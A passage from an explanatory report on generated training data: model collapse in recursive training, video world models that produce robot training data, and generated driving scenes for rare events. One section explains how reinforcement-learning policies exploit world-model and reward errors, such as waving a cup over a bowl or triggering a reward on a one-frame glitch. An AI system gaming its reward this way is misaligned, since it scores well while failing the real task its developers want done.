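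The same mixing ratio can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much real data there is. Kua and Song repeated the test on parts of CIFAR-10, retraining the generator each time. When they added one image generated by another diffusion model for each real image, ResNet-18 gained 2.1 points with a fifth of the real images, 0.7 with two fifths and 0.1 with three fifths. It lost 0.2 points with four fifths and 0.4 with all of them. The differences near zero could be chance, since each figure averages only three training runs and uses one generator. But the pattern is what we would expect from the bean example when someone pools real and generated data without adjusting the weights.

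In the same test, adding cropped, flipped and otherwise altered copies of the real images worked better than adding generated images at every amount of real data. Some of the large gains at high ratios of generated to real images also came with much longer training, because Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the training set. A classifier with eight generated images per real one therefore took nine times as many training steps as one trained on the real images alone. Altered copies reached most of the largest gains when the classifier trained for the same number of steps.

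### What happens when generators learn from generators?

In all these cases, a generator's output is used only to train a learner. But output can also train the next generator, either because developers retrain a model on its own output or because generated text and images end up on the web and are collected to train later models. Errors that would be harmless in a single round can then accumulate.

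The simplest example is a bell curve. Draw n numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own average, which always lies closer to the sample than the true centre does, so it slightly underestimates the spread. The expected variance after each round is

E[σ²ₖ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n)σ²ₖ.

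With n = 100, each round loses 1%, and after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

The median run keeps even less of the original variance, only about 13%, because the expected value is raised by a few runs in which the variance happened to grow. Correcting the estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance at 100%, but the median still falls to about 37%. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each fit carries over the previous fit's error and adds its own. After 100 rounds, it is typically 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it began.

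Rare events disappear first, because a round's sample can miss them by chance. The next generator may then never produce them, in which case no later generator can learn about them.

Shumailov and colleagues named this process "model collapse", and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made it widely known. They distinguished an early stage, in which models lose the rare parts of the distribution, from a late stage, in which models confuse different concepts and lose most of their variety. The early stage is easy to miss because overall scores can stay the same or even improve. In the best-known example, they retrained a language model on its own output for nine generations, after which it responded to a passage about the architecture of church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

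*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that build up in such a loop. They are sampling error, as in the bell curve, error because a model may be unable to represent the true distribution however much data it has, and error from imperfect training. Where the last two dominate, the output's spread may not shrink at all. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that when diffusion models were retrained on mixtures of real and generated samples, with only 10% fresh real samples in each round, the distribution gradually spread out.

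### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

The bell-curve loop discards all earlier data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that this is unrealistic, because old data usually remains available as new data, both real and generated, accumulates. It found that if each model trains on all the data so far, including the original real data, the error no longer grows without limit.

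The engineer's average shows why. Suppose each model knows the spread of the spills and has to learn only their average. The first model learns it from 100 real pours, and each later model adds 100 pours generated by the previous one to the pile. The newest batch is half the data for the second model, a third for the third and so on, so its sampling error counts for less and less. The mean squared error is

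(1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first model. If each model trained only on the latest batch, every term in the brackets would be 1 and the sum would grow for ever.

The same arithmetic gives the typical error of the hundredth model under various arrangements.

| What each new model trains on | Typical error of the hundredth model |
|---|---|
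| 100 pours from the previous model | 1.00 |
| 10 new real pours and 90 from the previous model | 0.23 |
| All earlier data and 100 pours from the previous model | 0.13 |
| The original 100 real pours and 100 from the previous model | 0.12 |
| The original 100 real pours and nothing else | 0.10 |

Keeping the real data prevents the failure in the top row, but none of the loops does better than ignoring the generated pours. This is as the data processing inequality would suggest, because no new information enters except in the second row. In that row, about 1,000 new real pours enter over the whole period. Using them directly, together with the original 100, would have reduced the error to 0.03, but the loop loses most of the information in them.

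Another defence is to generate more samples with each model. If each model's samples replace the old ones but their number grows in proportion to 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total error has the same ceiling as with accumulation. The hundredth model would then need 10,000 times as many samples as the first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that preventing collapse requires even faster growth in some cases.

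Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for regression models, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. They also showed that larger models can make the problem worse. Once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, their theory indicates that making it larger still may reduce the damage but not remove it.

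The bean example shows a simple version of this effect. If 1% of all pours come from a generator with a bias of 0.3, and the engineer pools everything, her average will be biased by about 0.003 however many pours she adds. At around 110,000 pours, the sampling error is about the same size, and adding more of the same mixture beyond that point improves the estimate little. "Collapse" is a somewhat strong word for this, since the estimate is excellent by most standards, even though the bias keeps it from becoming perfect.

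The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since one is about whether the error grows without limit and the other is about whether more data keeps reducing it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses another standard, by which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Accumulation fails by that standard, because the hundredth model in the accumulating loop has 10,000 pours and a typical error of 0.13, while 10,000 real pours would give 0.01.

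The remaining differences come from the assumptions. Accumulation helps because the original data is kept and each new batch has less influence than the last. Strong collapse needs a biased generator whose share of the data stays fixed as the dataset grows, and a learner that treats generated data like real data. If the engineer knew the bias and which pours were generated, she could reduce the weight of the generated ones as real pours came in, and the floor of 0.003 would disappear. People who collect text from the web often can't tell which of it is generated, so the pessimistic assumption is more realistic for web data than for a company's own training loop. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly summarises earlier theory as showing that a loop's stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data stays in the mixture, and how the amount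 of data changes from round to round.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) points out that the theory of strong collapse covers stylised models and that the accompanying language experiments used a small model on one narrow task. In the paper's own larger tests, textbook-style text generated from scratch often made models worse, in a pattern that resembled collapse, while most of the benefits came from rephrased human text. A rephrased article still contains what a person reported, so less of its content depends on the generator being right.

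### Can a verifier turn the loop around?

Developers often discard the worst generated data before training on the rest, which brings in information from outside the loop. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when the verifier that filters the data is imperfect.

Their verifier uses a rough estimate of the right answer and accepts a generated example if it is close enough to that estimate. In the bean example, the estimate might be an average spill that is 0.1 too high, and the verifier would reject any pour too far from it. A model fitted to the accepted pours then has an average closer to the verifier's estimate. Each round of generating, filtering and refitting moves the model's average a fraction of the remaining distance, until it matches the estimate. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change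 where the process ends.

This is an improvement only if the model's first estimate was off by more than 0.1. An estimate from 10 real pours that was off by 0.32 gets much better, while one from 10,000 pours that was off by 0.01 gets ten times worse. In the long run, this verifier gives the same accuracy as 100 real pours, as does the generator with a bias of 0.1, and a thousand more rounds would not improve it.

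Yi and colleagues predict that, with a slightly biased verifier, accuracy will improve over the early rounds and then level off or decline, because filtering removes some of the first model's random error before the verifier's bias has its full effect. The model reaches the true answer only if the verifier is unbiased, and even then it needs more than one round, however many examples the verifier accepts.

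An experiment on handwritten digits tested this. A generator began with 500 real images and retrained itself for 40 rounds, keeping the 10% of its images for each digit that a verifier judged most realistic. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. Its best score was 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. Without a verifier it deteriorated badly, and with verifiers trained on fewer real images it levelled off early or got worse.

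However, a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56. The verifier had passed on part of what it had learned from those images, which is useful if the developer has the verifier but not the images. When the images are available, training on them directly is faster and gives a better result.

A second test has the same limitation. A small language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds, and the researchers kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with summaries written by people. The model improved before levelling off, while an unfiltered version stayed roughly the same. This supports the theory, but anyone who has the human summaries can train on them directly. Filtering is more useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as when software can check a proof or a robot can try out a pour.

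A verifier can also cause the loss of variety it is supposed to prevent. If it keeps only the tenth of samples closest to the centre of a bell curve, the remaining variance is about half a percent of the original. A hundred rounds without a filter usually remove far less variance than that. Yi and colleagues selected the best images separately for each digit because the digits that were easiest to generate would otherwise crowd out the rest. Even so, they suspect that their verifier rejected too many unusual images. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 analysis by Qiao and colleagues in which biased selection sped up collapse.

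The developer can reduce this danger by having the generator supply only the questions. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a generator writes many candidate questions, a selection step picks those that target the current model's weaknesses, and a stronger, verified labeller answers them. Each new model starts from the same base model instead of its predecessor, and trains on all the verified answers so far. Errors in one model can then affect which questions the next one trains on, but not the answers. The drawback is that the labeller has to answer every question in the training set.

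## Do video-generating world models produce useful training data for robots?

There are few recordings of robots doing tasks such as pouring beans, but there is plenty of video of people handling objects. Developers of robot world models therefore usually start with a model trained on a large collection of video and adapt it to a particular robot using a much smaller set of recordings.

Four studies from 2026 adapted video-generating world models, used them to train policies, and tested the policies on physical robots. All four report some benefit, but most of the experiments lack a comparison that would show how much of it came from the generated data.

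### From video to a trained policy

World models for robots first learn from video. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) pretrained one, DreamDojo, on 44,000 hours (about five years) of first-person video of people. *DexTouch-WM* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *BWM* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) all started from Wan2.2, a publicly available video generator. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model trained on DROID, a large public dataset of robot recordings.

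Ordinary video contains no motor commands, so developers continue the training on recordings from their own robot, which pair every frame with the action taken. Jain and colleagues used 50 attempts at each task, and Zhou and colleagues used 120. Zhou and colleagues also calculated where each command would take the robot's gripper and drew a circle at that point in each camera's view. The circle's size shows how far the gripper is from the camera, and its colour shows how far the gripper is open. Because the circle already shows where the arm goes, the network mainly has to learn what the arm does to objects.

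The adapted model then generates trajectories, starting from a real camera image. The source of the actions varies between studies. In DreamGen, Jang and colleagues recovered them from finished videos, so a typed instruction could produce a trajectory for a task that nobody had demonstrated, but a recovered movement is only as good as the video. The four newer studies give the model the actions, and it generates only their consequences. Qin and colleagues reused actions from real recordings, while Jain and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues had a policy propose them. Because a policy makes mistakes, a filter or a reward then has to separate good attempts from bad ones.

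Finally, the policy trains on the generated trajectories, and engineers count how often it succeeds on the real robot.

### Can generated demonstrations replace real ones?

Qin and colleagues directly tested whether generated data can replace real data. Their robot has a five-fingered hand covered in pressure sensors, and their world model predicts both camera images and pressure readings. For each of four tasks, such as placing a phone on a stand, they had three batches of 100 real trajectories, A, B and C. They trained one set of policies on batches A and B, and another on batch B plus generated versions of batch A. The world model had never trained on batch A, and it generated each trajectory from only the real one's first observation and recorded actions.

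They did this with three existing robot policies and two versions of the world model. They adapted one version to the tasks with robot recordings from batches B and C, and the other with batch B and 100 demonstrations by people wearing gloves with the same sensors. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completing part of a task.

| Policy | 200 real | 100 real, 100 generated (model adapted on robot data) | 100 real, 100 generated (model adapted on robot and human data) |
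|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

Replacing half the real data with generated data lowered the score in five of the six cases. Each score averages 40 trials, ten per task, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, and even a difference of 0.13 could be. The generated data was probably somewhat less useful than the real data it replaced, but the experiment was too small to measure how much less.

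It also can't show that the generated half helped, because Qin and colleagues don't report results for a policy trained on the 100 real trajectories alone. If FTP-1 would also score 0.69 with only those, the generated trajectories added nothing. The missing baseline also makes the largest drop hard to interpret. X-VLA scored 0.6 at standing a bottle upright when trained with real data, but zero after training with data from the human-adapted model. The generated half may have made the policy worse, or 100 real trajectories may have been too few.

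This design would not save much work either, because someone had already steered the robot through batch A to record the actions, with the camera and sensors running. The experiment is best understood as a test of how faithful the generated observations are.

### Do they add anything to real ones?

Tan and colleagues report results on two tasks from WorldArena, a public set of tests for robot world models. Policies trained on their generated trajectories succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a policy trained on what the benchmark calls real data. Each policy made 200 attempts, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

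But the test ran in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, and the "real" data presumably came from that simulator too. The simulator defines what is correct, so a generated trajectory can at best match what the simulator would have computed. The 23-point advantage must come from something else, such as a larger or better-chosen set of examples or a difference in training. Tan and colleagues used 25 generated trajectories per task, but they took the 71.5% figure from the paper that introduced the benchmark and do not state how many trajectories it was based on. Their world model had been trained on 2,000 simulated recordings of 50 tasks, about 40 per task. Data from six other generators gave success rates between 14% and 58%, so not every world model provides this advantage.

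Their experiment on a physical robot arm is better evidence because it has the control that the touch experiment lacks. For each of six tasks, such as folding a towel or pushing a ball into a box, they trained one policy on 50 real trajectories and others on the same 50 plus 40 from a world model.

| Training data | Average success, six tasks | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 50.7% | 64% |
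| 50 real, 40 from WorldGym | 46.7% | 28% |
| 50 real, 40 from Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 52.0% | 64% |
| 50 real, 40 from Ctrl-World | 53.3% | 72% |
| 50 real, 40 from BWM | 71.0% | 88% |

With 25 trials per task, BWM's 20-point gain has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is very likely real. (One of the scores behind it, 58% for wiping a whiteboard, is impossible in 25 trials, but changing it to 56% or 60% would move the average by only a third of a point.) The other three generators' effects on the average are small enough to be due to chance. However, WorldGym's data clearly hurt towel folding, so adding generated trajectories can reduce performance on some tasks.

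The study does not include a comparison with 40 more real trajectories, which would show how useful the generated ones were. Those would have been easy enough to record. Recording 240 trajectories would take about two and a half hours, plus the time to reset the scene, if they averaged the 38 seconds that Ye and colleagues found in their robot data. Training the version of BWM for the simulated benchmark took about 929 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips, and the version for the robot took less. At this scale, recording more demonstrations would be simpler. Generation starts to make sense if the same model can go on to produce thousands of trajectories as useful as the first 40.

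Jain and colleagues studied the effect of increasing the amount of generated training data, in tasks such as pouring coffee beans from a cup into a bowl. Starting from a real observation, the π0.5 policy proposed several sequences of actions, and the world model predicted the outcome of each. A learned score then estimated how much better each outcome was than the policy's usual performance from that point. The best sequence became a training example if it beat that usual performance by a set margin. They collected 1,000 such segments for each of five tasks, and selected 1,000 segments from real recordings in a similar way.

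On average, policies trained on the generated segments did 4% worse than those trained on the real ones, and policies trained on both did 11% better than those trained on real segments alone. (These seem to be percentage points.) But the combined set was twice as large, and no policy was trained on 2,000 real segments for comparison, so the 11% gain could come from having more data of any kind.

The gain could also be partly luck. Jain and colleagues report 20 trials for the bean task. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time, its measured success rate over 20 trials is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates is typically off by about 14 points. If all five tasks had 20 trials, the difference between the averages would typically be off by about 6.5 points, so an observed gain of 11 points is compatible with a true gain between roughly −2 and 24 points.

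On the bean task, success rose as the generated set grew from 1,000 to 2,000 and then 5,000 segments, and at 5,000 it exceeded the success achieved with 1,000 real segments. But the runs with 5,000 segments also trained for longer than the smaller runs and had a peak learning rate ten times as high, which means each training step could adjust the policy further. These changes may account for some of the last improvement.

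Jain and colleagues also say that their model improved the original policy's success rate by 38% "without any real-world interaction". That is true only of the final stage, because the world model had already trained on 250 real robot attempts at the same tasks.

### Does practice inside a world model work?

A world model can also take the robot's place in reinforcement learning, and Zhou and colleagues have the most thorough evidence for this. Their policy receives generated views from three cameras and outputs a short sequence of movements, and the world model then generates the next eight frames. A classifier trained on real attempts determines from these frames whether the task is complete. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The policy learns nothing from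 a group of attempts if all eight succeed or all eight fail.

They first ran the method in RoboTwin, where they could compare the learned environment with the simulator it imitates. The table gives success rates over 256 random starting positions.

| Further training after imitation | Adjusting a bottle | Pressing a bell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Practice in RoboTwin, same amount of RoboTwin interaction | 68.8% | 79.3% |
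| Practice in Ctrl-World | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| Practice in the WoVR+ model | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Practice in RoboTwin, no limit on interaction | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Here a generator does reduce the data needed from the environment it imitates. With a limited number of attempts in RoboTwin, the policy did far better when it trained in a world model that had learned from those attempts than when it learned from them directly. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because the direct method wastes data by using each batch of attempts for an update and then needing new ones, while a trained world model can keep producing attempts. Some reinforcement learning methods reuse old attempts without a world model, but the table doesn't include one. Zhou and colleagues describe these methods as more data-efficient but often unstable.

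Zhou and colleagues began with a policy that had imitated 100 demonstrations of each of six tasks on a real two-armed robot. They recorded 120 further attempts per task, trained the world model on them, and had the policy practise in it for about 25,600 generated attempts (50 updates of 512 each). Average success on the real robot rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, with gains on all six tasks. With 20 trials per task before and after, the gain of 17 points has a margin of error of about 12 points. They did not compare this policy on the real robot with one that learned directly from the 720 extra attempts, for instance by imitating the successful ones.

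Using the same kind of world model to generate demonstrations worked less well. In RoboTwin, Zhou and colleagues combined 401 successful recorded attempts with 480 successful generated ones and trained the policy to imitate them all. Success at pressing the bell rose from 71% to 91% over 100 fixed starting positions, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% over random ones. The second gain is ten more successes in 256 trials and could be due to chance. The policy may have improved at particular starting positions rather than at the task in general. The comparison again lacks a policy trained on the 401 recorded attempts alone, so even the 20-point gain may owe little to the generated ones. Practice in the learned environment, by contrast, helped about as much with random starting positions as with fixed ones.

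Zhou and colleagues also checked how well their model predicts success on the real robot. They ran two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times in the model and 120 times in reality, and the six pairs of success rates had a correlation of 0.97. This is encouraging, but part of the correlation only reflects that some tasks are easier than others both in the model and in reality. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so a model that overestimated every success rate by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1.

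A good correlation between a world model's policy scores and real results doesn't guarantee good training data. The scores from Qin and colleagues' two world models agreed closely, and those from the human-adapted model matched real results better on average. Yet π0.5 and X-VLA both did worse when trained on data from the human-adapted model than on data from the other model.

### Vanishing objects, hidden forces and drift

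A conventional simulator stores a list of the objects in a scene, so a cup continues to exist when the robot's arm hides it. A video model has no such list and generates the next frame from a limited number of earlier ones. If the cup appears in none of them, it won't necessarily reappear when the arm moves away. When Tan and colleagues used other world models to generate videos of two cups being stacked, some cups went missing or ended up in the wrong arrangement.

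Giving the model more past frames helps up to a point. Tan and colleagues' model scored 41 out of 100 for how accurately it reproduced the robot's path when given the last four frames, 64 with the last eight, and 57 with the last sixteen. Always including the first frame of the scene also helped. Zhou and colleagues likewise keep the first frame and add a few recent ones at intervals, and Jain and colleagues combine the latest frames with widely spaced older ones.

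Contact causes a different problem because cameras don't record force. A firm grip and a grip about to fail may look the same, particularly when the hand covers the object. A model trained only on images can't reliably tell them apart, and a policy trained on its output may learn to hold a cup too loosely. Qin and colleagues therefore added touch. They trained their model on 5 hours of robot data and up to 100 hours of people handling objects in the sensor gloves, on tasks different from the robot's. On a standard measure of how well it predicts which sensors are in contact, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.55 with no human data and 0.71 with 100 hours. Ten hours of human data made almost no difference. At 0.71, the model still gets many contacts wrong.

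Beans and cloth are harder still, since small differences in the grasp lead to very different results. When Jain and colleagues trained the model only on DROID's general data, it could not predict how spilled beans would scatter across the table. It could after training on their own recordings, which suggests that DROID contained too little pouring. They still list granular and deformable objects among the model's weaknesses and suggest building in some physics. Schenck and colleagues did this for pinto beans in 2017.

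These errors grow over time because the model's output becomes its input. Zhou and colleagues trained a robot to pack a phone into a box in four stages, which takes about 700 control steps. At eight frames per prediction, this requires about 88 predictions in a row. Assuming for illustration that each prediction has a 1% chance of ruining the scene, only 41% of the generated attempts would reach the end intact. In their tests, objects drifted and disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded.

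They solved this by having the policy practise each stage separately, starting from real observations of the beginning of that stage, so that no attempt began with a long generated history. After equal practice on all four stages, the robot packed the phone in 15 of 20 real trials, compared with 6 before practice and 11 when every attempt started from the beginning of the task. The difference between 15 and 11 could be due to chance.

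Short attempts alone were not enough. When the amount of practice on each stage depended on how often the policy naturally reached it, the robot completed the last stage in only 4 of the 18 trials that got that far, compared with 15 of 16 after equal practice on every stage. The method also needs someone to divide the task into stages and supply recordings of each one. The starting points for the phone task came from 100 reference trajectories.

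### How does a policy exploit the model's mistakes?

Some errors in a world model are harmless because the policy never encounters them. But reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns reward, and exploiting an error may earn it more easily than doing the task correctly. Suppose the model shows beans landing in the bowl whenever the cup passes quickly above it. A policy trained in this model will learn to wave the cup over the bowl. Its score in the model will rise while its performance on the real robot falls, and the generated attempts won't reveal the problem.

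Even random errors in a model's scores create a bias when a policy chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose a robot considers several ways of pouring that would work equally well, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The highest score will be too high by about 1.0σ on average with 4 candidates, 2.5σ with 100, and 3.2σ with 1,000. The more thoroughly a policy searches, the more its choice depends on the model's errors. Systematic errors are worse, because a policy can exploit the same error in every round of training and learn to rely on it.

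World models trained mostly on successful demonstrations tend to make one such systematic error, overestimating how often a policy succeeds. Tan and colleagues ran the same policy on their robot and in several world models. On the robot, it pushed the ball into the box 32% of the time. It succeeded 80% of the time in Ctrl-World and 96% of the time in a version of BWM trained only on successes. A model with no misses in its training data is unlikely to generate one. When the researchers added failed attempts to the training data, the predicted success rate for this task fell to 36%, and the average error over all six tasks fell from 37 percentage points to 15.

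The world models of Qin and colleagues also overestimated how well policies would perform, despite a penalty for visible physical errors. In reality, the π0.5 policy scored 0.45 at placing shoes, but it scored at least 0.9 in both models. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that models trained only on DROID tended to underestimate how often policies would succeed, and that further training on a mixture of successes and failures corrected much of this.

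A policy may also exploit errors in the reward. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the classifier judges images from a single moment, without information about what the robot did, and the reward stands once the classifier has registered a success. If an error in the video made a lid jump into place for one frame, the robot could therefore earn the full reward. Jain and colleagues report a milder weakness. Their reward sometimes failed to distinguish precise from imprecise placement of a marker, and they tried to limit the effect by requiring a clear margin before a segment entered the training set.

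Most defences keep the policy close to situations that the model has learned from real recordings. One is to start from real observations in the middle of a task. Another is to smooth the random variations that a policy needs to discover better actions. Zhou and colleagues found that independent variations at every time step made the robot's movements jittery, which worsened the model's predictions, so they shifted each short sequence of movements as a whole. After 50 updates, the policy succeeded at adjusting the bottle in RoboTwin 91.8% of the time with smooth variations and 74.2% with jittery ones.

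Developers can also update the world model. In WoVR, the system that WoVR+ builds on, the improved policy ran in the real environment for a limited number of attempts, and the world model trained on the results before practice resumed. This corrects errors in the world model that the policy would otherwise keep exploiting, because a real attempt shows the beans on the table. *WorldSample* (2026), as Zhou and colleagues describe it, ties generated experience to real trajectories and controls how much of it the policy uses. All these measures use some real data to keep the generated data accurate.

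### Have the generators been tried on anything new?

Generators would be most valuable for objects or tasks missing from the recordings, such as a jug when the robot has practised only with cups. The four studies mostly didn't test this.

| Study | Real recordings of the tested tasks in the world model's training | Other data behind the world model | Did the policy face tasks missing from the model's robot data? |
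|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 200 robot trajectories per task, or 100 robot and 100 human | Wan2.2's video, 100 hours of human touch, 5 hours of robot data | No |
| Tan and colleagues (physical robot) | Recordings from the same scenes, number not stated | Wan2.2's video | No |
| Zhou and colleagues (physical robot, six tasks) | 120 attempts per task | Wan2.2's video | No |
| Jain and colleagues | 50 attempts per task | DROID and a pretrained image encoder | No |
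| Jang and colleagues | None for pouring water | Internet video, recordings of picking up and putting down objects | Yes |

In the four newer studies, the generator was trained on recordings of the tasks it was meant to help with. Their successes are evidence that a generator can help when recordings of a task are few, by letting a policy learn more from a hundred attempts than it could from those attempts alone. They are little evidence that it can help with tasks that haven't been recorded. Pretraining on outside data may still have contributed a great deal, since a model that had to learn what a towel looks like from 250 attempts would probably do very badly. But none of the four studies compared policies trained using a pretrained generator with policies trained using one without pretraining, so the size of that contribution is unknown.

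Two results give indirect evidence of how far the outside data generalizes. The hours of human touch data improved predictions for a robot on tasks that the people had not performed, though there were also robot recordings of those tasks. And before Jain and colleagues trained their model on their five tasks, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.56, compared with 0.86 afterwards. A correlation of 0.56 is somewhat useful, but too weak for a developer to choose safely between two similar policies.

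Jang and colleagues' humanoid, which got better at pouring water without any demonstrations of it, remains the clearest case of a generator supplying a task that the robot data lacked. Jain and colleagues cite *Interactive World Simulator* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) among early signs that generated trajectories may improve policies, but say it is still unclear how much. A developer could measure this for new tasks by using robot recordings that contain only cups and having the generator produce pours from jugs. The developer would then compare the resulting policy on real jugs with one trained on the cups alone and another given a hundred real jug pours.

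## Can generated scenes supply the rare events that driving fleets seldom record?

Driving fleets record enormous amounts of routine traffic but very little of what leads to crashes, whereas robots that handle objects lack recordings of most tasks. Driving also has well-developed conventional simulators, so a learned generator has to offer something they don't.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, according to Understanding AI. By the end of June 2026, Waymo (2026) counted more than 270 million fully autonomous miles. The two road figures aren't directly comparable, because nearly all of the earlier 20 million miles must have been driven with a human driver on board. As late as 2023, Waymo (2023) reported only about one million miles without one.

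The current simulated total is less clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions "tens of billions" of simulated miles, but the wording could mean either per week or in total.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over those 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. A driving policy that had to learn from its own crashes would have few examples, and they would become scarcer as it improved.

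### How does an engineer ask for a rare event?

A driving world model can take in both the car's actions and a set of conditions that describe the scene. During training, the conditions describe what each recording contains. To generate a scene, an engineer chooses the conditions.

The British company Wayve has published two such models. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) generates video guided by earlier video, text and the car's own actions. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds much finer control over the scene. Wayve trained it on about 25 million two-second clips, or 14,000 hours, from Britain, the United States and Germany.

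Text control relies on CLIP, a network that converts pictures and descriptions into comparable strings of numbers. GAIA-2 trains on the numbers for pictures, and an engineer can later give it the numbers for a sentence instead, such as a request for a snowy mountain road. To control the layout, the engineer draws a three-dimensional box for each road user, giving its position, size, direction and type, and the model generates a vehicle or pedestrian there. The engineer can also blank out part of a real video and have the model insert a car, or partly obscure the video with noise and have the model regenerate it in different weather.

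The engineer can make the car ahead brake suddenly or speed through a junction by moving its box from frame to frame. The engineer can also create an emergency by changing the actions of the model's own car. Russell and colleagues gave the model real frames and a command to steer into oncoming traffic. In the generated video, the oncoming car swerved out of the way, although nobody had specified its path. A real driver might do the same, but the training data probably contains few head-on encounters from which the model could learn this.

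During training, Russell and colleagues hid each condition 80% of the time, so an engineer can specify a few conditions and leave the rest to the model. For unusual scenes, they use classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes one prediction with the conditions and another without them, then exaggerates the difference. This makes the scene follow the request more closely, but the model learns nothing new about the event.

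Waymo (2026) introduced its own world model in February, which users can similarly control through driving actions, scene layout and language. Waymo adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it to produce both camera images and readings for lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo can generate scenes with things its fleet has never encountered, such as an elephant or a tornado. Those videos can show how an elephant looks and walks, but they contain no readings from Waymo's lidar. Waymo also converts ordinary dashcam footage into simulations, and says this gives the highest degree of realism and factuality.

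### Did the videos lead to better driving?

Waymo's announcement includes videos of flooded streets, a fire and a lorry facing the wrong way, but it reports no measured change in driving. Russell and colleagues measured picture quality, how realistic the motion was, and whether road users appeared in the positions set by the boxes. They didn't report training a driving policy on the generated videos. Autonomous Vehicle International relays Wayve's claim that early simulated tests with the next model, GAIA-3, closely matched results on the road. If so, GAIA-3 would be useful for testing, though not necessarily for training.

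The companies may still benefit. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes simulation as essential for both training and testing, including on potential collisions. But outsiders can't tell how much of Waymo's safety record comes from simulation, let alone from generated scenes. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls it a key open question how much photorealistic generation improves planning.

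The clearest case of people using a driving policy trained in a learned simulator is openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. In 2025 the company released a policy that used a world model for planning but still trained on video from a conventional simulator. The policy in *openpilot 0.11* trained on both video and plans from a world model, which had learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving.

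The policy drives inside the world model while the program adds errors to the policy's steering and speed. The world model also receives frames from a later moment in the scene, so it can output actions that return the car to where it should be. The policy learns to copy those actions, which provide the examples of recovery that human recordings mostly lack.

The old simulator could handle only small changes in speed, and policies trained in it often failed to settle at a sensible speed on motorways. The company reports that the new policy is better at this and at reacting to parked cars, and that users of the test version now prefer its speed control to the conventional system. This is evidence of better everyday driving, but the company gives no crash data or results for rare events.

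It also predicts that a policy won't exploit the world model's errors as long as the policy is a smaller network than the world model. That seems optimistic, because if obstacles tended to fade from the generated video as the car approached, even a tiny policy could learn to drive straight at them.

### What have controlled tests found?

Published tests that compare policies or detectors with and without generated scenes are few, and the main ones for planning took place in simulation.

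Detection, meaning finding other road users in the sensor data, is the easier case. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) trained a detector on 1,000 real clips. Adding generated clips raised its score for locating objects in three dimensions by 14.5 percentage points, a 55% improvement, which implies a rise from about 26 to 41. The paper compares this to having 9.3 times as many real clips. Detection also improved in rain, fog and darkness. These gains don't come from the 1,000 clips alone, because the generator builds on models trained on much more video. The labels are also relatively reliable for detection, since the developer specifies where the cars are and the generator only renders them.

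Better detection wouldn't have prevented most of the collisions examined in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested two driving policies on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that reconstructs real streets in software and either places a vehicle in the policy's path or moves one into it. One policy, DiffusionDrive, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions but still failed to avoid it, because routine driving had taught it to recognise cars but not how to evade them.

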